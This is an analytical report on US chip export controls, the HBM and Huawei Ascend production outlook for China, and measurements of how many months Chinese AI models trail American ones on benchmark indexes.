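CXMT's record so far is mixed. It began mass-producing HBM2, an older type of HBM, in 2024, about two years earlier than expected, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. HBM3 was due in the first half of 2026, but in April ZDNet Korea reported in *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* that CXMT was still ordering only enough materials to make samples. In its forecast *Escape Velocity*, the consultancy Futurum puts China just one generation behind in HBM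 and expects the gap to close fairly soon. Counting generations overstates China's progress, though, because a company can reach a new generation while throwing away most of what it makes.

Until now Chinese companies have mostly used foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before American controls on HBM took effect, and smugglers have brought in more. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

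### Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will ship 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in H100 equivalents. The breakdown by memory type shows how much of Huawei's output China could repeat without foreign parts. The last column is calculated from each chip's speed.

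| Chip | Memory | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about 14 per cent of the compute, equivalent to 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects output based on Chinese HBM to reach around 1 million H100 equivalents by 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's.

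The 4 per cent figure counts every Ascend that Huawei makes, while the 1 per cent figure for 2028 counts only those with Chinese HBM, so the two don't show a fall. Production of Ascends with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years and double relative to Nvidia's output. The 2028 figure also leaves out any chips with slower memory, the largest group in 2026, so it probably understates Huawei's total.

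The conclusion that Huawei will remain far behind is more certain than the exact percentage. Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei does with Chinese HBM, even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* separately forecasts that Huawei will reach 5 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, on assumptions generous to Huawei.

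Huawei has far less compute than Nvidia mainly because it is short of memory, but as it gets more memory, its weaker chips will probably account for more of the gap. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects those figures to be 11 and 9 by 2028. Multiplying the two figures for each year gives Nvidia about 200 times as much total compute in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028.

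Huawei says its next chip, the Ascend 960, will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (City News Service, *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*, 2026). However, finishing a design sooner does not increase the supply of memory.

Running models is a better market for Huawei than training them, because running them often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Nvidia's better software probably shifts both comparisons in its favor in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips have since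 made some progress, and according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they now run popular models and are beginning to power training runs.

### One data centre seen from above

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia offers a partial check on these production estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on each building. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the cooling equipment indicates roughly how much electricity the servers can draw. Cottier and Bye found four buildings with enough cooling for AI chips, and judged from signs such as moving fans that three were running.

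They then estimated which chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. Their total is about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e. The plausible range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because nobody outside Huawei has counted the chips. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and its capacity of 81,000 H100e is not far below the roughly 100,000 chips that the largest American training runs used in 2025. It is weaker evidence of home production, because most of its chips are 910Cs, and an examination of that model found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that another building, with Ascend 950s, will open around February 2028 and bring the site to 141,000 H100e. That building will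 be better evidence of what Chinese factories can supply.

### A bigger share of a constrained market

Market-share figures seem to tell a different story from the production estimates.

| Period | Share of Chinese market held by Chinese chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 41% | IDC |
| 2025 | 45% | TrendForce |
| First half of 2026 | about 64% | IDC |
| 2026, forecast | nearly 90% | TrendForce |
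| 2027, forecast | 83% | UBS |
| 2028, forecast | 88% | UBS |

TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, gave its 2026 forecast in *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026). The figures from IDC, another research firm, come from 世界新聞網's *瑞銀：中國AI晶片境內市占率 2028年料達88%*. The figures from the Swiss bank UBS come from 聯合新聞網's *瑞銀：陸AI晶片規模將暴衝 本土廠商明年市占率超過八成*.

These estimates do not all count the same chips. TrendForce covers only high-end ones. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia's chief executive said in May that the company's share there was zero. IDC's figure may include less advanced chips, or chips that reached China unofficially. Nvidia's share has still clearly fallen, since it supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI compute before the controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West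 on compute*.

Chinese chipmakers can supply a larger share of their home market without China getting more chips overall. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026. If their share of the market also rises from 45 to 90 per cent, the whole market would shrink slightly, because imports would fall by more than home production rises.

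The table below starts with 100 chips a year in China and 1,000 in the world. That ratio is roughly right, since Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of all AI compute since 2022 at about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. The example assumes world supply doubles in a year and all chips are equally fast.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 45 | 82 |
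| Imported chips | 55 | 9 |
| China's total | 100 | 91 |
| World total | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chinese-made share of China's market | 45% | 90% |
| Chinese-made share of the world | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| China's share of the world | 10% | 4.6% |

China's chipmakers have nearly doubled their output and taken over the home market, yet China now has less than half its former share of the world's chips. If denial worked perfectly, Chinese companies would have the whole home market, however few chips they made.

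UBS expects Chinese companies to ship 5.5 million AI chips in 2028 but still fall 20 to 30 per cent short of demand, mainly because of limited memory supply and foundry capacity. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between supply and demand. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese chip companies raised prices by 20 to 50 per cent in September 2026.

UBS's forecast of 5.5 million chips in 2028 also fits fairly well with China having a low share of world compute. Huawei's next chip should match one H100 if it doubles the 950's speed. If all 5.5 million chips did so, China would make the equivalent of 5.5 million H100s in 2028, while Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce nearly 100 million.

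### Old centrifuges and old chips

Even basic centrifuges can produce weapons-grade uranium, and a state can make up for their low output by running more of them or waiting longer. Once it has enough working machines, further denial can slow the growth of its arsenal but cannot keep it from a first weapon. If Kemp is right that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges, a state may reach that point early.

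As with old centrifuges, a state can use many slow chips in place of fewer fast ones and train a model that is just as good, if the software works and there is enough electricity. The difference is that the amount of computing the state needs changes over time. Better methods keep reducing it if the state wants a fixed capability, but it grows if the state wants to match its rival.

Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 shows how much these aims differ. At 1 million H100e a year, Huawei would make 100,000 H100e, enough for a very large training run of 2025, in about five weeks. But if the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and last equally long, a run in 2028 would need 12.5 million H100e (100,000 × 5^3), which Huawei would take more than 12 years to make. Growth may well slow before then, since 12.5 million is about an eighth of what Nvidia is expected to produce that year.

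Denial can buy more time with chips than with centrifuges if the aim is to stay ahead, because mastering an old chip design does not end the shortage. It buys less time if the aim is to keep China from a particular capability, because home-made chips will eventually be enough to reach it. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, an analysis by the consultancy Creative Strategies, argues that China needs only enough local compute to keep its AI work going and may never match the leading American chips.

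### Did the controls speed up Chinese production?

Beijing was pushing to make its own chips well before October 2022. The memory maker CXMT was founded in 2016, and CNews' *Дерзкий новичок из Китая взялся за выпуск передовой памяти для ИИ-ускорителей* (2026) puts its share of the world market for ordinary memory at 2 per cent or less in 2021. By mid-2026 it was 10 per cent. CXMT was also mass-producing HBM2, partly with American equipment exported under licence, some months before Washington restricted HBM sales in December 2024.

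The controls probably pushed Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips sooner. TrendForce says China has sped up its efforts since losing access to high-end foreign chips. But it also credits government encouragement to buy Chinese chips in 2026, so it is hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

Events since December 2025 suggest that Beijing's policy matters a great deal to Chinese chipmakers' market share. That month Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and TrendForce forecast that Chinese chips would take about half the high-end market there in 2026. By August 2026 it had raised the forecast to nearly 90 per cent. The Chinese share rose even though American policy had loosened, because Chinese officials discouraged imports. Critics of the controls can reply that the controls are the reason Beijing distrusts American suppliers.

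Having more customers does not help chipmakers much while they cannot fill their existing orders. Shortages of memory and advanced lithography limit Huawei's output, and the controls worsen both. The price rises give Huawei more money for the future, but it cannot use that money to buy machines that ASML is not allowed to sell. Controls on finished chips therefore probably increased demand for Chinese chips, while controls on memory and equipment probably reduced the supply. Overall, China has probably made fewer chips so far than it would have with free access to foreign equipment, though its companies might then have had less reason to make them.

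There is better evidence that the controls changed the direction of Chinese engineering. Huawei plans to fit more transistors into its chips without finer printing by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The controls leave many of the necessary machines unrestricted. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030. Nvidia plans to stack denser logic two years earlier, so the technique may help Huawei without closing the gap with Nvidia.

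### What would settle the matter by 2028

The factories and the chips themselves would provide better evidence than market shares, which will not settle the dispute because both sides expect them to rise.

| Evidence in 2028 | If denial still works | If China is escaping it |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's yields for HBM | Still around 30% | Close to SK Hynix's 70% |
| Wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month | Far below 100,000 | About 100,000 or more |
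| Parts inside new Ascends | Foreign memory or dies still common | Almost all Chinese |
| China's AI chip output | Around 1 million H100e | More than 5 million H100e |

The figure of 100,000 wafers is a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI uses in its model. SemiAnalysis estimated 5,000 for the end of 2025, so CXMT would have to expand twentyfold in three years. Even if it does, low yields would still limit its output of usable chips.

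Analysts also disagree about how many advanced logic wafers China can make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 80,000 wafers a month in 2027 at the 7-nanometre generation or better. Morgan Stanley expects only 20,000 for the whole country that year, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tự chủ 76% chip GPU AI sau 4 năm*, although its figure covers a wider range of processes and so ought to be larger. Perhaps Morgan Stanley counts only wafers for AI chips. The disagreement will matter more once CXMT can supply enough memory, because logic wafers could then become the bottleneck.

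China's factories will also need foreign suppliers for some time after its chips contain only Chinese parts. In January 2026 UBS's China semiconductor analyst said that China was estimated to make around 20 to 30 per cent of its chipmaking equipment itself, and a smaller share for advanced chips, according to 聯合新聞網's *分析：大陸算力國產化 H200晶片放行不影響趨勢*. If Dutch and Japanese companies are still servicing those factories in 2028, their governments could slow production by ordering them to stop.

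## How far Chinese models have trailed since 2022

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States, but its best models have usually trailed the best American ones by months rather than years. Estimates of the gap differ, even for a single model. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model. DeepSeek's own paper says that V4 "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). A week later the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the model about eight months behind.

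These figures are lags, so they do not show how much the chip controls delayed China.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last day on which no American model scored more than one point higher. The lag is the time between the two days. From 2023 to the end of 2025, it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

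The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch AI's scores begin in January 2023, so they don't cover October 2022, when the controls started.

A small change in the tolerance can change the measured lag by months. In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese model in the data, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 146.8. The difference is slightly more than the one-point tolerance, so the lag counts from o3's release and comes to eight months. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, Qwen3-Max would have counted as o3's equal, and the lag would have been about five months, counted from July, when xAI's Grok 4 beat o3. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153, far wider than either tolerance.

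The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as good as GPT-5 and counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025. Epoch AI's rule would count only from when an American model clearly beat GPT-5, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro did in November. In late April 2026, a model equal to GPT-5 would therefore have trailed by more than eight months under CAISI's method and about five under Epoch AI's. This probably explains some of the disagreement, though CAISI also fitted trend lines to each country's best models and again found a lag of roughly eight months.

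For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because most leading Chinese models are open and the American leaders are closed. From January to May, the best open model trailed by four months on average. But Epoch AI used a generous test of catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model simply had to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months.

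Six months seems the fairer figure. The average gap in those months was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to achieve. Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models.

### CAISI's exam

CAISI treats AI models like students sitting exams of varying difficulty. Its method, adapted from item response theory, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

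chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Because the method estimates each task's difficulty, it can put models on one scale even if some took different tests.

A 400-point lead on that scale means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

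On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included two whose tasks are not public. PortBench, which CAISI wrote, asks a model to rewrite a program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a set of puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen.

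| Test | Tasks public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | Yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% |

One explanation for this pattern is contamination, the leaking of test questions into training text. According to *GLM-5.3*, in the newsletter Interconnects, many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on, and mild tuning of this kind is standard across the industry. American companies do it too, so contamination exaggerates Chinese companies' relative progress only if they do it more or gain more from it.

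Contamination is at most part of the explanation, because the private tests are also harder. Opus 4.6 scored over 90 per cent on the science and mathematics questions, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 Pro trailed by 14 points on the cyber test, which is public but hard.

CAISI has an interest in the result because it is an agency of the government that wrote the chip controls, and nobody outside can check PortBench. But Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who has no such stake, found something similar. He calculated that Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones, according to the Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

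CAISI's next major test suggested a shorter lag. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and rated its ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. But the main results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, slightly below V4 Pro, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80. The fall from eight months to six may therefore be partly due to the change of tests.

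### Why a percentage gap is not a length of time

Some analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage difference in test scores. On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence said that top Chinese models were only 3 per cent behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). It used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. The gap had been about 9 per cent in May and 15 per cent earlier in the year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index also uses percentages and describes the gap as "effectively closed", according to the website Tech Jack Solutions.

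A percentage becomes a length of time only if one knows how fast the leader's score was rising:

lag in months = score gap / leader's gain per month

The LiveBench gap is 2.3 points. That would be a lag of a little over two months if the leading score had been rising by one point a month, or about nine months if it had been rising by a quarter of a point a month.

The percentage also depends on how hard the test is. Suppose that a follower is exactly eight months behind, and that this means its odds of solving any given task are a third of the leader's. CAISI's formula then gives these scores:

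| Test | Leader | Follower | Follower's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 10% | 4% | 64% |
| Hard | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Easy | 95% | 86% | 9% |
| Very easy | 99% | 97% | 2% |

The lag is eight months in every row. As models improve, a fixed test moves down the table, and the percentage gap shrinks even if the lag stays the same. Real scores show the same effect. Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 13 against 26 for Claude Opus 4.8 on long programming tasks, a shortfall of 50 per cent, but 81 against 85 on a test of computer commands, a shortfall of 5 per cent.

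Bloomberg Intelligence may well be right that DeepSeek has gained ground, but LiveBench alone cannot show by how many months.

### Cyber security

Governments have studied the lag most closely in cyber security, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the two tests behind the July estimate.

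The first test had 70 tasks, such as finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. The second was a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, about seven months behind, and V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025. The Institute treats the second test as weaker evidence because it involved few scenarios. A model might also fail it because of poor long-range planning rather than poor hacking. The Institute thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not tune them for the tests.

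Another study, by Lyptus Research, put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). The study also found that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open models can handle cyber tasks about half as long as closed models can.

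By October the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for Epoch AI, found that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware later presented this as the general gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the study measured only cyber ability.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

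The apparent lag was shortest in July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. It was the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by Arena, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of 35 benchmarks.

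*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, calculates K3's lag in several ways.

| Scale | Lag from the nearest American models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Artificial Analysis, a research firm, combines benchmarks using weights it chooses. More than half of its index came from tests of AI agents and short programming problems, where Moonshot also reported its best results. Epoch AI's method estimates how hard each benchmark is, so a high score on an easy test adds little. K3 did poorly on Epoch AI's advanced mathematics problems, where it still trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. The writer computed the ECI score from early results, so it may have changed since.

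The trend lines give longer lags than the nearest models do because K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model of its date. A trend line gives little weight to a single strong release, which may be luck, but this also makes the trend line slow to show a real change of pace.

The newsletter also covers the harder question of how long China will need to catch up with the current frontier, which requires a forecast. If the ECI trend continues, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched to a limited group in April 2026, in about March 2027. That is 11 months after the launch, about twice K3's measured lag. The forecast is longer because Mythos Preview was a larger advance than American companies usually make, and the measured lag doesn't reflect that advance until a Chinese model comes close to matching it.

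British and American government testers jointly found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at cyber attacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

The gap then widened on the broad indexes. K3's preliminary ECI score in July was about 156. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, close to the top (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Even if Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored five points higher than K3, it would trail Fable 5.2 by 13 points, compared with an average gap of 8 points in the spring.

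Artificial Analysis also shows a large gap. In late November it gave Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, a score of 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The firm had recently changed its index, adding tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse, such as one of how often a model makes things up, so these scores are not comparable with those from July. Tom's Hardware says that Chinese models could now fall up to nine months behind, but this projection depends partly on whether American companies can stop distillation.

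### Which way the lag has moved

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 14 months (May 2024) | About 8 months (December 2025) |
| Epoch AI, open models | 3 months on average (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months on average (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI, all subjects | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026), with different tests |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber | 6 to 10 months (2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |
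| Bloomberg Intelligence, LiveBench | 15% (early 2026) | 3% (October 2026) |

The only clear change in the lag is its fall from more than a year in early 2024. Since then it has mostly been between four and nine months, with no consistent trend. Analysts have disagreed about its direction even at the same date. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that when CAISI published its V4 Pro results, its chart showed the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis had it roughly constant.

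In Epoch AI's two rows, the lag for open models was less than half the lag for Chinese models, even though the best Chinese models are nearly all open. This is probably partly because open models include American ones, such as Meta's Llama series, which led the Chinese ones in the early years.

Release dates add a few months of noise to the measured lag. It is shortest on the day a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month each month until the next one. CAISI and most journalists measure it soon after a release, which makes Chinese companies look closer, whereas Epoch AI averages over every day. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases in late 2026 because it had less access to chips, and postponing a model lengthens the measured lag even if the model is finished. American companies also hold models back. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its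 limited launch, so the American lead was longer inside the company than the launch date suggests.

Marketing also makes the lag harder to estimate. In February 2026, Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* put Chinese companies within three months of the top American models, citing GLM-5, which Z.ai meant to compete with Claude Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5 scored about the same as o3, which was then ten months old.

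Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for most of 2026 on tasks that developers could not easily prepare for. This is close to CAISI's two results and Barry's cyber figure, and it overlaps with Ihle's range for private tests. Public benchmarks generally show a lag two to four months shorter. If the next Chinese models do not come close to Fable 5.2, the lag will keep growing and pass nine months during 2027.

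## How much of the gap the chip controls explain

The chip controls explain some of the lag between Chinese and American models only if they left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had, and if that shortage delayed its models. There is fairly good evidence that the controls reduced China's compute. It is much harder to show that the shortage caused the lag, because several other things could produce a lag of about the same length.

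### Adding up the channels

ChinaTalk counted the compute available to Chinese companies by adding four sources together:

| Source | Median, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign chips | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
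| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total is probably too wide. Its low and high ends are roughly the sums of the low and high ends of the four estimates above it, so China would reach 4.8 million only if all four estimates were far too low. If the errors are independent, a range of about 2.2 to 4 million is more reasonable.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide, or about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production records that about 10 per cent of the compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States. The two estimates are compatible because customs records miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those rentals, ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.82 million H100e, or 9 per cent.

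A reader of the ChinaTalk article found another check, a speech in which a Chinese official claimed 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second, and an H100 does about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers. If the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, the claim comes to about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count of the chips inside the country. If the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, it comes to only half as much.

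The United States has about seven times as much compute on its soil as China. The ratio falls to about five if China is credited with the chips it rents. For ownership alone, King projects a ratio of more than 20 in 2026.

### What China would have had without the controls

China's small share of the world's chips doesn't by itself show that the controls worked, since China might have bought fewer chips anyway. The best available estimate of the controls' direct effect comes from *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which tentatively puts compute at about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies than it would be without sanctions. If that is right, the money that bought 1.82 million H100e inside China would otherwise have bought about 2.9 million, so the controls reduced China's purchases by at least a million H100e.

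The true loss could be larger, because prices don't measure what companies could not buy at all. Tencent said in 2025 that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. It was keeping its AI chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers.

Since December 2025, however, Beijing has been responsible for part of the shortage. If 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for import approval, their compute equals about a fifth of the total in ChinaTalk's count.

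### From missing chips to later models

The formula derived earlier for a follower whose compute grows as fast as the leader's is

lag = ln k / ln G

Here k is how many times more compute the leader has, and G is the yearly growth in the leader's effective compute, counting both more chips and better methods. Turned round, it gives the compute gap that a measured lag implies:

k = G^lag, with the lag in years

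| Lag | Compute gap if G = 15 | Compute gap if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 times | 5.5 times |
| 7 months | 4.9 times | 7.3 times |
| 9 months | 7.6 times | 12.8 times |

*China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, cites Epoch AI for a lag of seven months. A lag of that length implies that the leader has about five to seven times as much compute, which is also the ratio between the two countries' compute stocks.

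The compute ratio between the leading laboratories ought to matter most, but nobody outside them knows it. Spending gives a rough idea. AI Futures Project says that, according to public reports, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. If the 60 per cent markup also meant that each dollar bought them less, American companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6), which also falls within the range.

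The agreement is encouraging but proves little. Across the plausible lags and growth rates, the formula gives gaps from about four to thirteen times, so agreement was likely. A pure imitator, like the hypothetical state B, would also keep a steady lag, whatever its supply of chips.

The formula also fits the earlier record poorly. In May 2024 the best Chinese model trailed by 14 months on Epoch AI's index, which would imply a compute gap of 24 to 53 times. By the end of 2025 the lag was about eight months, which would imply a gap of only six to ten times. It is hard to believe that the compute gap narrowed so fast, even though Washington had tightened the chip rules in between. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, so 14 months may overstate the normal lag then, but Chinese developers must also have been gaining from something other than chips.

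### Money

American companies can spend far more than Chinese ones. BOFIT cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that American corporations invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese ones in 2025. In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Chan blames China's shortage of compute on both the controls and limited capital, but doesn't say how much each contributes.

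AI Futures Project's two numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the chip controls explain. The table starts from the 6.4-fold gap, which implies a lag of about eight months if G is 15 and six and a half months if G is 30. It then shows how much of that lag would remain without the controls, which depends on whether the controls also reduced Chinese companies' spending.

| Gap in chip spending without the controls | Delay due to the controls, G = 15 | Delay due to the controls, G = 30 |
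|---|---|---|
| 4 times, as in 2025 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| None | 8 months | 7 months |

In the top row, Chinese companies had less money than American ones, and the controls only raised the prices they paid for chips. In the bottom row, the controls explain the whole lag, because Chinese companies would have spent as much as American ones if they could have bought the same chips.

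The bottom row is implausible. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups such as Moonshot lose money. Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the three months to September 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026).

The top row probably understates the effect. In the same quarter, Tencent made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan and invested 81.4 billion, more than in all of 2025, so a lack of cash can hardly explain its low spending that year. A lack of chips also reduces revenue, because a company cannot charge for a service it has no chips to run, and low revenue puts off investors.

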